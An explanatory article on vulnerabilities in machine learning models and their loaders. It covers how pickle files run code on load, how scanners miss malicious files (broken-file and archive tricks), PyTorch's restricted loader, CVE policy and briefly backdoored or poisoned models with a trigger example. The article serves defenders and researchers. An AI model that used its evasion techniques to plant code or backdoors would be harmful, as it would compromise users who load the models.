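# Vulnerabilities in machine learning models and their dependencies, including backdoors and remote code execution

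## What a model contains and what counts as a vulnerability

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step as it processes example data. Training a good model is expensive, so most people who want one download it from a model hub, a public repository of models. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, held more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues wrote *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Users load the downloaded files with free software libraries, then run the model or train it a little further.

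This practice exposes users to two kinds of harm. The files, or the software that reads them, may let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The model may also pass every test and still contain behaviour that somebody planted, hidden among millions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

### From training to loading

Suppose a research group trains a small chat model to answer questions about gardening. Its engineers write a program that trains the model and saves it to disk. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such a program a model saver. The program uses a core library such as PyTorch for arithmetic and for saving files. It usually also uses a more specialised library built on the core one, which for language models is often Hugging Face's Transformers. Both libraries need further packages, which need packages of their own. The libraries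 and all these packages are the program's dependencies.

Serialization turns the objects in the computer's memory into files. The model artifact is the whole folder of files the group ends up with, not just the weights.

| Part | What it holds | What reads it on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers, often several gigabytes of them | PyTorch, by way of Python's pickle module, or the safetensors library |
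| Configuration | Settings such as the number and size of the model's layers, usually in a JSON text file | Transformers |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for cutting text into numbered pieces | Transformers and its companion tokenizers library |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | The Jinja template engine |
| Bundled code (optional) | Python files for a design that the library does not yet include | The Python interpreter |

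The group uploads the folder to a hub. A user installs Transformers and its dependencies, then writes a loader, which may be two lines containing little more than the model's name. Transformers downloads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape, fills in the weights and prepares the tokenizer. Rebuilding objects from saved files like this is called deserialization. The chat template runs later, when the user sends the first message.

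File formats differ in how much of a model they hold. Safetensors stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on a personal computer, packs weights, tokenizer and usually the chat template into one file. Pickle, Python's built-in format, stores a sequence of instructions that can call functions, which lets it rebuild almost any object. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Digregorio and colleagues point out that using a weights-only file still requires trust, because the user has to get the code for the model's architecture from somewhere.

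The specialised library can also disable a safeguard in the core library. Kellas and colleagues describe flair, a language library with a popular model that identifies names in English text. The model needs functions that PyTorch's restricted loading mode blocks, so flair's loading function turns that mode off. Someone who follows flair's documentation may never learn that the restriction existed.

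### Vulnerabilities, malicious models and backdoors

The CVE Program, which keeps the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means leaking secrets, changing data without permission or stopping a service. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This second part is important for models because it makes the definition depend partly on what a product's makers promised, and software can be dangerous while doing exactly what its makers said it would.

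A malicious model is an artifact deliberately built to harm whoever loads or uses it. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) looked for models that perform dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running command-line instructions, without the user's knowledge. This criterion works for searching through files, but it would miss a model whose only fault is in its answers. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker runs instructions on a victim's machine without physical or prior access to it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only under a chosen condition called the trigger.

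Vulnerabilities can be distinguished by the repair they need. If a library contains a flaw, its developers correct it and users update. If a file contains malicious instructions and the library executes them as designed, updating doesn't help, so the user has to avoid the file or the format. If someone has altered the model's behaviour, the user needs a different model, even though the libraries may have no flaws and the files may contain no code.

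Some attacks need both a malicious model file and a flaw in the library that loads it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found flaws in three libraries published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple that let a model file with malicious metadata run code when loaded. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) adds that a conventional flaw can lead to an attack on the model itself. For example, an intruder who breaks into a training server through an ordinary bug can tamper with the weights there.

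### CVE records and CVSS scores

A CVE is a numbered entry in the catalogue, such as CVE-2026-4372, where the first number is a year. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers and publish the records. They include software companies, open-source foundations, national response teams and firms that pay researchers for bug reports. The CNA whose remit covers a product most directly, often the product's maker, gets the first opportunity to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign a number. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, so a flaw in a library gets a single record however many programs depend on it.

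The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The CNA, or another body such as the US standards agency NIST, chooses a value for each of eight properties, and a formula turns those values into a score. OSV, an open database that matches vulnerabilities to package versions, republishes two records with different scores. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) covers a flaw in Transformers, scored 7.8. OSV's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) concerns scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, and has a score of 9.8.

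Both records rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, worth 0.56 each, and treat the damage as confined to the system that contains the flaw. For such cases CVSS version 3 uses these formulas:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

The score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, rounded up to one decimal place. Both attacks have low complexity (0.77) and need no privileges (0.85). In the scikit-learn record, the attack comes over the network (0.85) and needs no user action (0.85), which gives an exploitability subscore of 3.887 and a total score of 9.8. In the Transformers record, the attack is "local" (0.55) and needs user action (0.62), which gives an exploitability subscore of 1.835 and a total score of 7.8.

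In CVSS, "local" can describe an attack in which the victim opens a hostile file, even if the attacker is far away, so the label can apply to a flaw whose summary contains the phrase "Remote Code Execution". The scikit-learn flaw also involves loading a hostile file. The two-point gap comes from what the scorer assumed about how the software would be used, and 9.8 fits a server that automatically loads files uploaded by strangers. Enginsight's *CVE-2020-13092* attributes that score to NIST. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that assigned the CVE number, gave no score, and Debian, a Linux distribution, marks the same issue "unimportant".

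### Which problems receive a CVE

The scikit-learn record is also the standard example of a loader that runs code from a hostile file, as its documentation warns. The function, joblib.load, reads a format built on pickle. MITRE's *CVE-2020-13092* is tagged "disputed", with a note that the function is documented as unsafe and that users are responsible for using it securely. Such behaviour would not normally receive a CVE today, though there are exceptions.

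PyTorch's *Security Policy* gives the developers' view that "Pytorch models are programs". The project does not treat the risks of running untrusted models as vulnerabilities in PyTorch, just as an operating system is not at fault for running a program the user chose to start. The CVE rules largely support this view. CNAs may exclude default settings that are widely known and consistently documented, and they should not count a well-documented, non-default setting that an authorised user selects. A CVE also does little good when no fix is coming. The scikit-learn record lists versions up to 0.23.0, but in 2025 Digregorio and colleagues still described the library's pickle-based loading as allowing arbitrary code "by design", so a tool that only compares version numbers would miss the problem in newer releases.

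The developers' case is weak because it assumes that users know the risk. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models. When the script used PyTorch with its restrictions off, 25 of them did not raise the risk of arbitrary code execution. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts. The CVE rules also direct a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision to err on the side of assigning a CVE ID.

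Newer guidance from the CVE Program, written for a pilot with leading AI laboratories, instead advises against assigning CVE identifiers where the exposed installation is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. Practice remains uneven. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) lists a deserialization flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0, scored 7.8, to which the project had not yet responded. At the CVE Board (2025), some members wanted a panel to settle permanently disputed records, while others preferred to publish both views and let users judge. The developers' argument seems strongest where a user must deliberately choose the unsafe behaviour, and much weaker where it is the default, as unrestricted loading was in PyTorch before version 2.6.

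A setting that is meant to block code but fails to is a much easier case. Transformers has an option called trust_remote_code that controls whether Python code shipped with a model may run. In versions before 5.3.0, according to OSV, one field in a configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code regardless of that option. Victims who had followed the documented procedure did not get the protection they were explicitly promised. The bug-bounty platform huntr assigned a CVE. OSV has similar records for PyTorch's restricted mode, including *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, whose reporter pointed out that PyTorch's own documentation treated the mode as safe, and *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), which concerns memory corruption.

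Even here, developers sometimes disagree about what they promised. Keras, another machine learning library, has a loading option named safe_mode. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras silently ignored the option for files in an older format, and reported this to Google, which coordinates security reports for the project. Google's security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and explained that it no longer treated safe_mode as a security boundary. The Keras team disagreed and fixed the flaw, and Google, acting as CNA, assigned CVE-2025-9905. The option's name implies protection whether or not the security team promises it, and in the same survey, the number of people worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8 of 53 when safe_mode was on.

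A translation model could work perfectly except that it drops the word "not" from any text containing the phrase "blue harbour". This backdoor would not normally receive a CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a CVE number would help users find and fix that particular model. Most attacks on models fail both tests because they exploit properties that all models share. NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

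The CVE rules could allow that exception. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they may assign a CVE to a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, and the rules list backdoors as an example. CNAs also must not base their decision solely on the product's use of AI. On this reading, the translation model might qualify if an intruder had tampered with a well-known publisher's release, but probably would not if the attacker had built and published it themselves.

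Companies differ on what counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025), itself a CNA, excludes model behaviour problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules), from its CVE policy. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that model poisoning falls outside the existing catalogues and that vulnerability sharing needs to expand to cover such threats. For now there are few other places to record them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, in AVID, a separate database for AI. Reporting a flaw to the vendor can also be hard. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure channel.

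### Where an attacker can stand

The easiest way to attack is to publish a malicious model. Casey and colleagues assume an attacker with a Hugging Face account who uploads a malicious model disguised as a genuine one, or who intercepts a user's download. Attackers can also send the model by email or share it in a cloud folder. They cannot control the victim's settings and must wait for someone to load the file.

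An attacker can also compromise a dependency, for instance by hijacking a maintainer's account and releasing a new version that contains malicious code. The code then reaches every machine that installs that version, even if the models on those machines have not been tampered with.

Poisoning starts earlier, with the training data. The attacker places chosen examples where a developer will collect them, and the developer's own training run then creates the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machines or the user's.

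Other attackers reach a running server over the network. Developers often spread training across many machines, and PyTorch's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checks. Anyone with access to that network can run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. PyTorch documents this behavior and, under its policy, doesn't count it as a vulnerability either.

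## How loading a pickle file runs code

Almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues. A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file runs it, so the attack doesn't need a bug in Python.

### A program for a small machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine". This machine is software inside Python that reads instructions, called opcodes, in order. It keeps objects on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes things at the top. It also has numbered slots, called the memo, for objects that will be used again, such as when two parts of a model share the same object. The last opcode is always STOP, and whatever is then on top of the stack becomes the loaded object.

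Most opcodes only put data on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text, or gather data into a list. A few import functions and call them. This complete pickle file, 29 bytes long, prints the word "hello":

| Opcode | In the file | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | `c`, then the names `builtins` and `print` | Imports Python's print function | print |
| MARK | `(` | Adds a marker to show where the arguments begin | print, marker |
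| STRING | `S`, then `'hello'` | Adds the text | print, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | `t` | Packs everything above the marker into a tuple, a fixed list of values | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | `R` | Removes the function and the tuple, calls the function with those arguments and adds the result | None |
| STOP | `.` | Returns the top object | empty |

Loading the file returns None, Python's value for "nothing", because print displays text without returning a result. The word appears during loading, even if the program never uses that value.

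The file contains the name of the print function but none of its code. Python looks the name up on the computer that loads the file. *Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011) explains that Python searches everywhere it can import from, so the loading program doesn't need to have used the function before. An attacker can therefore choose from Python's whole standard library and every package the victim has installed. The Python documentation's *pickle* page has an example much like the one above, but it calls os.system, which passes text to the operating system as a command. The command only displays "hello world", and the result left on the stack is 0, the usual code for success. A harmful command would run the same way, with the privileges of whoever loaded the file.

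The pickle machine has no loops, comparisons or arithmetic of its own. This protects users very little, because a single call can run a function without those limits. Python's built-in eval function, for example, evaluates text as Python code.

Removing REDUCE wouldn't solve the problem either. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive opcodes into those that import something, those that invoke it and those that alter an existing object. Besides REDUCE, the invoking opcodes include NEWOBJ, which creates an instance of a class, and BUILD, which can call a method that restores an object's saved state. The altering opcodes can change objects that belong to the running program rather than the model.

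Harmless models need these opcodes too. Casey and colleagues show the opcodes for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They import a class called SimpleNN, create an empty instance of it and fill in its values. If Python blocked all imports and object creation, it could not rebuild the network.

### How \_\_reduce\_\_ writes the call

When a program saves an object, Python generates the opcodes that will rebuild it, so programmers rarely write them by hand. Numbers, text and lists have their own opcodes. For other objects, a class can define a method called \_\_reduce\_\_, which returns a function, a tuple of arguments and up to four optional items, such as saved settings. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, followed by REDUCE. When someone loads the file, REDUCE calls the function with those arguments, which should recreate the original object.

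Some objects need a function call to be restored. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps its weights in a separate file. The library's \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns its file-reading function and the file's name, so loading the pickle also reads in the weights.

However, Python does not check that the function has anything to do with the object. A class can ask for any call it likes:

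```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

When Python saves a Greeting object, it writes the name of the print function, the word "hello" and the opcode that will call the function with that word, but it doesn't print anything. Loading the file prints "hello" and returns None instead of a Greeting object. The victim doesn't need a copy of the Greeting class, because the file does not refer to it. Current versions of Python write more compact opcodes than those in the table, with the same effect, and still accept the old ones.

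The call happens while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model's weights. By the time the loading function returns, the machine has executed every opcode up to STOP, so testing the model's answers or checking that the loaded object is a neural network cannot prevent the call.

A malicious file can also pass those checks. Casey and colleagues inserted a harmless command that lists the files in the current folder before the digit network's own opcodes. The machine runs the command, then the rest of the file, and returns a working network to the user.

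Downloading a pickle file does not run the code in it, but viewing the file's contents might, because the command in Python's pickle module that displays them loads the file. For files from untrusted sources, the Python documentation recommends pickletools, a separate tool that lists the opcodes without executing them. Scanners for malicious models also inspect files before they are loaded.

### Early warnings

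Python's developers knew about the danger long before people shared neural networks this way. The *Security* page of the Python 2.2 documentation advised programmers never to load pickled text of dubious origin. It also described a "huge security hole" in Python's own library, whose module for handling web cookies tried by default to unpickle any cookie it received. As a safeguard, the pickle machine in version 2.2 checked whether a programmer had marked a function as safe before calling it.

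The developers replaced this check with a warning in Python 2.3. In January 2003, Python's creator told colleagues on a mailing list that unpickling data from an untrusted source was "insane" and that nothing could help (van Rossum, 2003, *new features for 2.3?*). In a design document later that month, *PEP 307*, van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the check gave "a false sense of security", because nobody had done the thorough audit needed to show that it worked and bugs in version 2.2 made it easy to get around. They thought it better for people to know that a format is insecure than to trust one that nobody had properly examined.

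Not all developers heeded the warning. Slaviero reported in 2011 that he had met some who did not know about the problem and others who did not believe anyone could alter their pickles.

Kellas and colleagues date the publicity about pickle's dangers to 2011, when Slaviero presented his work at the Black Hat security conference. The flaw was already well known, but the published attacks were simple demonstrations, and there was no public guide to exploiting it. Slaviero supplied a guide and software that automated much of the work, so attackers needed much less expertise. According to SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011), the talk also demonstrated flaws in web applications, peer-to-peer software and a security product.

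### Why machine learning adopted pickle

Pickle was convenient because it comes with Python, which most machine learning software uses, and can save most objects without extra code. JSON, a common and safer text format, cannot by default store types of object that programmers define themselves. Researchers also often want to save more than the weights. Casey and colleagues note that PyTorch's files can include the model's architecture and the current state of training.

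PyTorch's saving function, torch.save, uses pickle. Its loading function therefore runs the pickle machine, and a PyTorch model can carry the same hidden calls as any other pickle. So can files saved with joblib or with dill, an extension of pickle that can save more types of object. Users may not realise they are loading a pickle, since PyTorch models usually have names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth, and the pickle may be inside a ZIP archive.

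Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the danger as an acceptable risk when machine learning was still young. Researchers who load only their own or their colleagues' files face little risk from pickle. The risk became much harder to justify once people routinely started from strangers' models. Hugging Face released safetensors as a safer alternative in September 2022.

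One practical advantage pickle still has over safetensors is that it saves large checkpoints faster. Developers regularly save these snapshots during training so they can resume after a crash. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the two formats on 11 models and reported that pickle wrote checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more 1.26 to 1.51 times faster, which saved up to 7.84 seconds on an 18 GiB language model. Safetensors read every checkpoint 1.24 to 1.87 times faster. Pickle therefore benefits people who train large models and save them often, while people who download those models get slower loading and most of the risk.

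Kellas and colleagues write that pickle also remains in use because developers are familiar with PyTorch and because converting models between formats can cause problems. Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself can save models with safetensors, which may reduce one of these obstacles.

### How common pickle models are

Kellas and colleagues surveyed model formats on Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, identifying the formats from file extensions. The last survey, which produced the 44.9% figure given earlier, covered 16,661 repositories. Those containing pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. Repositories that also had safetensors models accounted for 1.70 billion of these, and those with only pickle models for over 400 million. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

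These figures count repository downloads. Someone who downloads from a repository with both formats may never open the pickle file, so 2.1 billion is too high an estimate of how often people load pickle models. But 400 million is too low, because it excludes everyone who used the pickle file when both formats were available.

According to figures that *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose fourfold from 500 million over about two years. The number of repositories in the sample grew about sevenfold, from 2,296, so the rise in downloads does not show that pickle was gaining on other formats, and its share may even have been falling. *PickleFuzzer* also cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023, although other studies that predate the one by Kellas and colleagues put the share between 41% and 55%.

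The newest measurement is much lower. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They also checked more carefully whether files needed pickle. Of 10,125 files with suspicious extensions, 580 did not, so a study that relies on extensions alone may slightly overcount pickle files.

The 44.9% figure covers popular models of every age, while the 9.3% figure, from a little over a year later, covers only new models, so comparing them doesn't show how much pickle's overall share changed. Old repositories stay online, and many people still use them. The lower figure suggests that most people who publish successful new models have moved away from pickle, which fits Hugging Face's description of safetensors as the default format on its hub. Prominent exceptions include files from OpenAI, NVIDIA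 and IBM, and the most popular pickle model in the newer sample had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

Neither study covers repositories with fewer than 1,000 monthly downloads, where a newly uploaded malicious model would normally start. The figures are therefore a better guide to how many people depend on pickle than to where an attack is likely to begin.

### When a repository has both formats

Many publishers who convert a model to safetensors keep the old pickle file so that existing software still works. If the user's software loads the safetensors copy instead, the pickle machine never executes any malicious opcodes in the pickle file.

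The pickle copy matters when a program opens it. An old script may load that file by name, or use a library version that cannot read safetensors. Some software may fall back on pickle when the safetensors file is missing, for instance because a company's internal mirror copied only part of the repository. A user who requests an earlier version of the repository may get one from before the conversion. A repository can also hold several models in different formats, so a safetensors file does not guarantee that every model has a safe copy.

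The two copies may not match, either. Suppose the gardening group converted its chat model to safetensors and left the pickle file in place. An intruder who gets into the group's account could replace only the pickle file. Anyone who tested the safetensors copy would find nothing wrong, but a user whose old script still loads the pickle file would run the intruder's code.

Users can avoid this by downloading only the safetensors file, or by setting their software to refuse other formats. If a repository offers only a pickle file, converting the model locally is still dangerous, because an ordinary conversion begins by loading that file.

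## Scanners, restricted loaders and safer file formats

Users can guard against hidden calls in an untrusted model in three ways. A scanner inspects the file before it's loaded and reports suspicious contents. A restricted loader runs the file's instructions but blocks any import or call outside an approved set. A format such as safetensors contains no instructions, so loading a file only copies numbers into memory. Each method is safer than the one before it but less flexible. A scanner doesn't restrict what users can load, while safetensors can't store Python objects at all.

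### How scanners judge a file

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each uploaded file. One of them is picklescan, an open-source tool that Matthieu Maitre develops and maintains, according to The Hacker News. Picklescan extracts the names of the functions that a pickle file imports, marks those on its denylist as dangerous and those on its allowlist as harmless, and leaves the user to judge the rest. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. Fickling, from another security company, Trail of Bits, instead uses an allowlist. By default it permits a few of Python's built-in functions and types and flags everything else.

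Static scanners read a model file without executing it. ModelTracer, built by Casey and colleagues, instead loads the model and monitors the system calls the program makes. It raises an alarm if the program starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. Any malicious instructions in the file run during loading, so the test needs an isolated machine.

General antivirus software detects few malicious pickle files. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) collected 79 such files from Hugging Face. The antivirus program ClamAV detected 3.8% of them, and VirusTotal, which combines dozens of antivirus engines, recognised 7.7%. However, the researchers sent VirusTotal only a fingerprint of each file, so it could recognise only files that somebody had already submitted.

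### Why a denylist stays incomplete

The case against denylists rests on four premises:

1. A pickle file can call any function that Python can import on the victim's machine.
2. Many of those functions can do harm, including some that look innocent but pass their arguments on to a dangerous one.
3. Nobody can list all the harmful functions, because packages keep changing and anyone can publish a new one.
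4. A scanner can't simply forbid every function it doesn't recognise, because ordinary models need many of them.

If all four hold, some harmful functions will always be missing from the list.

Pickle's design lets a file name any importable function unless a restricted loader blocks it. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched Python's standard library and three packages that AI frameworks commonly depend on, and found 133 functions that an attacker could use. More than half are in the standard library, which comes with Python. The true number is higher, since 8 of 150 candidates that the search had discarded looked usable when the team rechecked them.

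One computer with a fixed set of packages has a finite number of functions, so a patient team could examine them all and list every one an attacker could use. A scanner on a public hub can't take this approach, because its users have different packages installed and new versions appear constantly. However, an attack that uses a function from an unusual package works only on victims who have that package.

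Some ordinary models need functions that look suspicious. Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but files for the popular YOLO image-recognition models also use it to rebuild the model. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular new repositories and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models. Hugging Face had also marked 2,998 files "caution", about a third of those with a scan result. Liu and colleagues warn that users may stop reading alerts if many of them are for harmless files.

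The argument therefore holds for scanners that classify a function by its name, but it is weaker against a tool that examines what the file does with the function. Denylists can also still catch a lot of real malware, because many attackers reuse well-known methods. Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious models, nearly all of them found on Hugging Face, and ModelScan caught 75. Of the nine it missed, five used functions that were not on its list.

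### The nullifAI files

Even a complete denylist would fail if the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. It named the technique "nullifAI". The models were in two repositories, and each file began with instructions that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer through which the attacker can send commands. Shortly after those instructions, the pickle data became invalid.

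A pickle loader executes each instruction as it reaches it, so a malicious call placed before a damaged part of the file runs before the loader stops with an error. ReversingLabs found that picklescan instead checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. To confirm the difference, the researchers made a harmless pickle that writes a short text file, and a second copy with a small fault near the end. Picklescan warned about the intact copy. It reported an error but no dangerous function for the damaged copy, although loading that copy still created the text file.

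The test proves the flaw in picklescan, but the hub may have missed these files for another reason. ReversingLabs thought the likely reason was that their publisher had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP. The compression also made an attack less likely to succeed, because PyTorch's loading function can't open 7z files by default and a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs considered the models closer to a proof of concept than to a campaign. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* mentions signs that researchers had uploaded them, but adds that researchers' demonstrations usually avoid causing harm, whereas these models contained a working reverse shell. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months.

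ReversingLabs reported the files on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

### Detection rates against newer attacks

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch more widely. Machine learning frameworks accept pickles inside many combinations of archives and compression, and the team found 22 such loading paths in five frameworks. For each path, they built a file containing a plainly dangerous call that all four scanners they tested recognise in an ordinary pickle. The scanners, two of which run on Hugging Face, all missed the call in 19 of the 22 cases. The team also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, and seven of these got past all four scanners.

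In a separate test, the team put each of the 133 harmful functions in a standard pickle file that every scanner could read. The best scanner, Protect AI's online service, missed 89%, and the others missed nearly all. Protect AI has since updated its service in response to some of the findings.

Framework developers' responses varied more. Keras's developers closed one loading path, while those of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, considered another an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in its NeMo toolkit but postponed a decision on a second for a year, saying it could not fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable".

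Treating every failed scan as a warning would add to a hub's false alarms. Of the pickle models that Qin and colleagues sampled, 685 (about 7%) had no valid Hugging Face scan result. They inspected all 685 and found none malicious.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models using three new methods, all of which rely on code from outside the pickle file. Picklescan and ModelScan caught none of them. ModelTracer caught 89% and raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless models. Fickling caught all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of the harmless models, so its verdict is almost useless. The experiment was narrower than it looks, because the team wrote only 20 malicious programs for each method and inserted them at random into 1,000 models. A scanner that misses one program therefore misses dozens of files.

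Pradhan and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier work by testing scanners on 57 models built from the functions that Liu and colleagues had found. Picklescan caught 7 and ModelScan caught none. Because these functions were not new, the misses are harder to explain by a lack of time to update the scanners.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's restricted loader replaces the normal pickle interpreter with one that has an allowlist. It accepts only the functions and types that PyTorch needs to rebuild arrays of numbers, and stops with an error when a file refers to anything else. It checks the same instructions it is about to execute, so unusual compression or damage near the end of a file can't conceal instructions from it.

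PyTorch added the loader as an option (weights_only=True) in version 1.13 in late 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues date the change in default to November 2024, but PyTorch released version 2.6.0 in January 2025.

In April 2025 PyTorch published an advisory for CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious model run code even when the user had switched the restrictions on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. The OSV copy of the advisory credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery. Version 2.6.0 contains the fix, so the flaw affected people who had turned the restrictions on themselves in older versions, but not those who received them by default.

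The advisory doesn't explain the cause. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a 2025 Black Hat conference talk, probably describes the same flaw. PyTorch can also store a model as a program in a format called TorchScript. According to the summary, PyTorch handled TorchScript files with separate code that the weights-only rules did not cover.

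Other projects had relied on the setting, including vLLM, a program that serves language models. Its developers had switched the setting on to fix a loading flaw. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357* warns that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

Zhou found a second flaw, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0 in January 2026. The loader failed to check some instructions and some declared data sizes, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. Its severity score in OSV is 8.8. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an entry to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) that recorded no known exploitation. Both flaws are ordinary bugs that an update removes, but an updated denylist still omits functions that nobody has thought to block.

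The loader's main drawback is that it also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that the loader forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Their models used only 36 forbidden functions, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe. Some libraries, such as NeMo and flair, instead turn the restrictions off for all their users.

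Pradhan and colleagues also tested the loader, which stopped every model built with two of their methods but only 39 of the 1,000 built with the third. That method requires the victim to have already installed the attacker's Python package. Such a package can run code by itself, so this result mostly reflects the danger of installing unknown packages. An attacker could more simply write loading instructions that turn the restrictions off. Users may not find this odd, because some harmless models come with the same instructions.

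### How PickleBall writes an allowlist

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall so that restricted loaders would reject fewer harmless models. It writes a separate allowlist for each type of model, rather than one for all models, by analysing the source code of the library that made it. A harmless pickle needs only the functions that rebuild an object of that type, so any other function in the file is suspect.

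Take the library mentioned earlier that keeps its weights in a separate file. Its class Model contains an object of the class Tensor, whose \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns the file-reading function. PickleBall builds the policy as follows:

1. It starts with a queue containing only Model.
2. Model has no \_\_reduce\_\_ method, so PickleBall adds Model to the list of permitted imports. It then puts any subclasses and the types of Model's attributes, here Tensor, in the queue.
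3. Tensor does have a \_\_reduce\_\_ method, so PickleBall adds the reading function to the permitted imports and also to a shorter list of permitted calls. It would queue the types of the function's arguments as well, but the only argument is a file name, which is plain text.
4. The queue is empty, and the policy is complete.

A malicious file that tries to call os.system fails because the analysis did not find that function. The list of permitted calls is shorter than the list of permitted imports, which adds protection when the analysis is too permissive. In tests, the policies permitted at least 767 imports for each library but no more than 64 calls.

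The analysis can also be too strict. Python programs can attach data to an object after creating it, such as notes about a training run, and the class definition may not mention this data. When PickleBall encounters a forbidden import, it therefore puts an inert placeholder where the object would go. It raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder, and many models run without ever using it.

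In tests on the 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones made with 16 libraries, PickleBall stopped all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%), with the same results as normal loading. The weights-only loader also stopped every malicious model but loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%). All 95 of its failures came from four of the 16 libraries, including flair and two versions of YOLO, so PickleBall's advantage depends heavily on which libraries a test includes.

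PickleBall failed on 44 of the 63 YOLO models because their files refer to some functions by inconsistent names. It also rejected two speech models that the weights-only loader accepted. These models load a second pickle file when used, and that file needs a function that the policy doesn't allow.

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a policy, and enforcing it made loading 1.75% slower. That slowdown was measured with the Python version of pickle, but most users run a faster version written in C. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work properly. None of the malicious models was designed to defeat PickleBall, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who had read its policies. Such an attacker might combine permitted calls into something harmful, though the researchers knew of no attack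 that does this.

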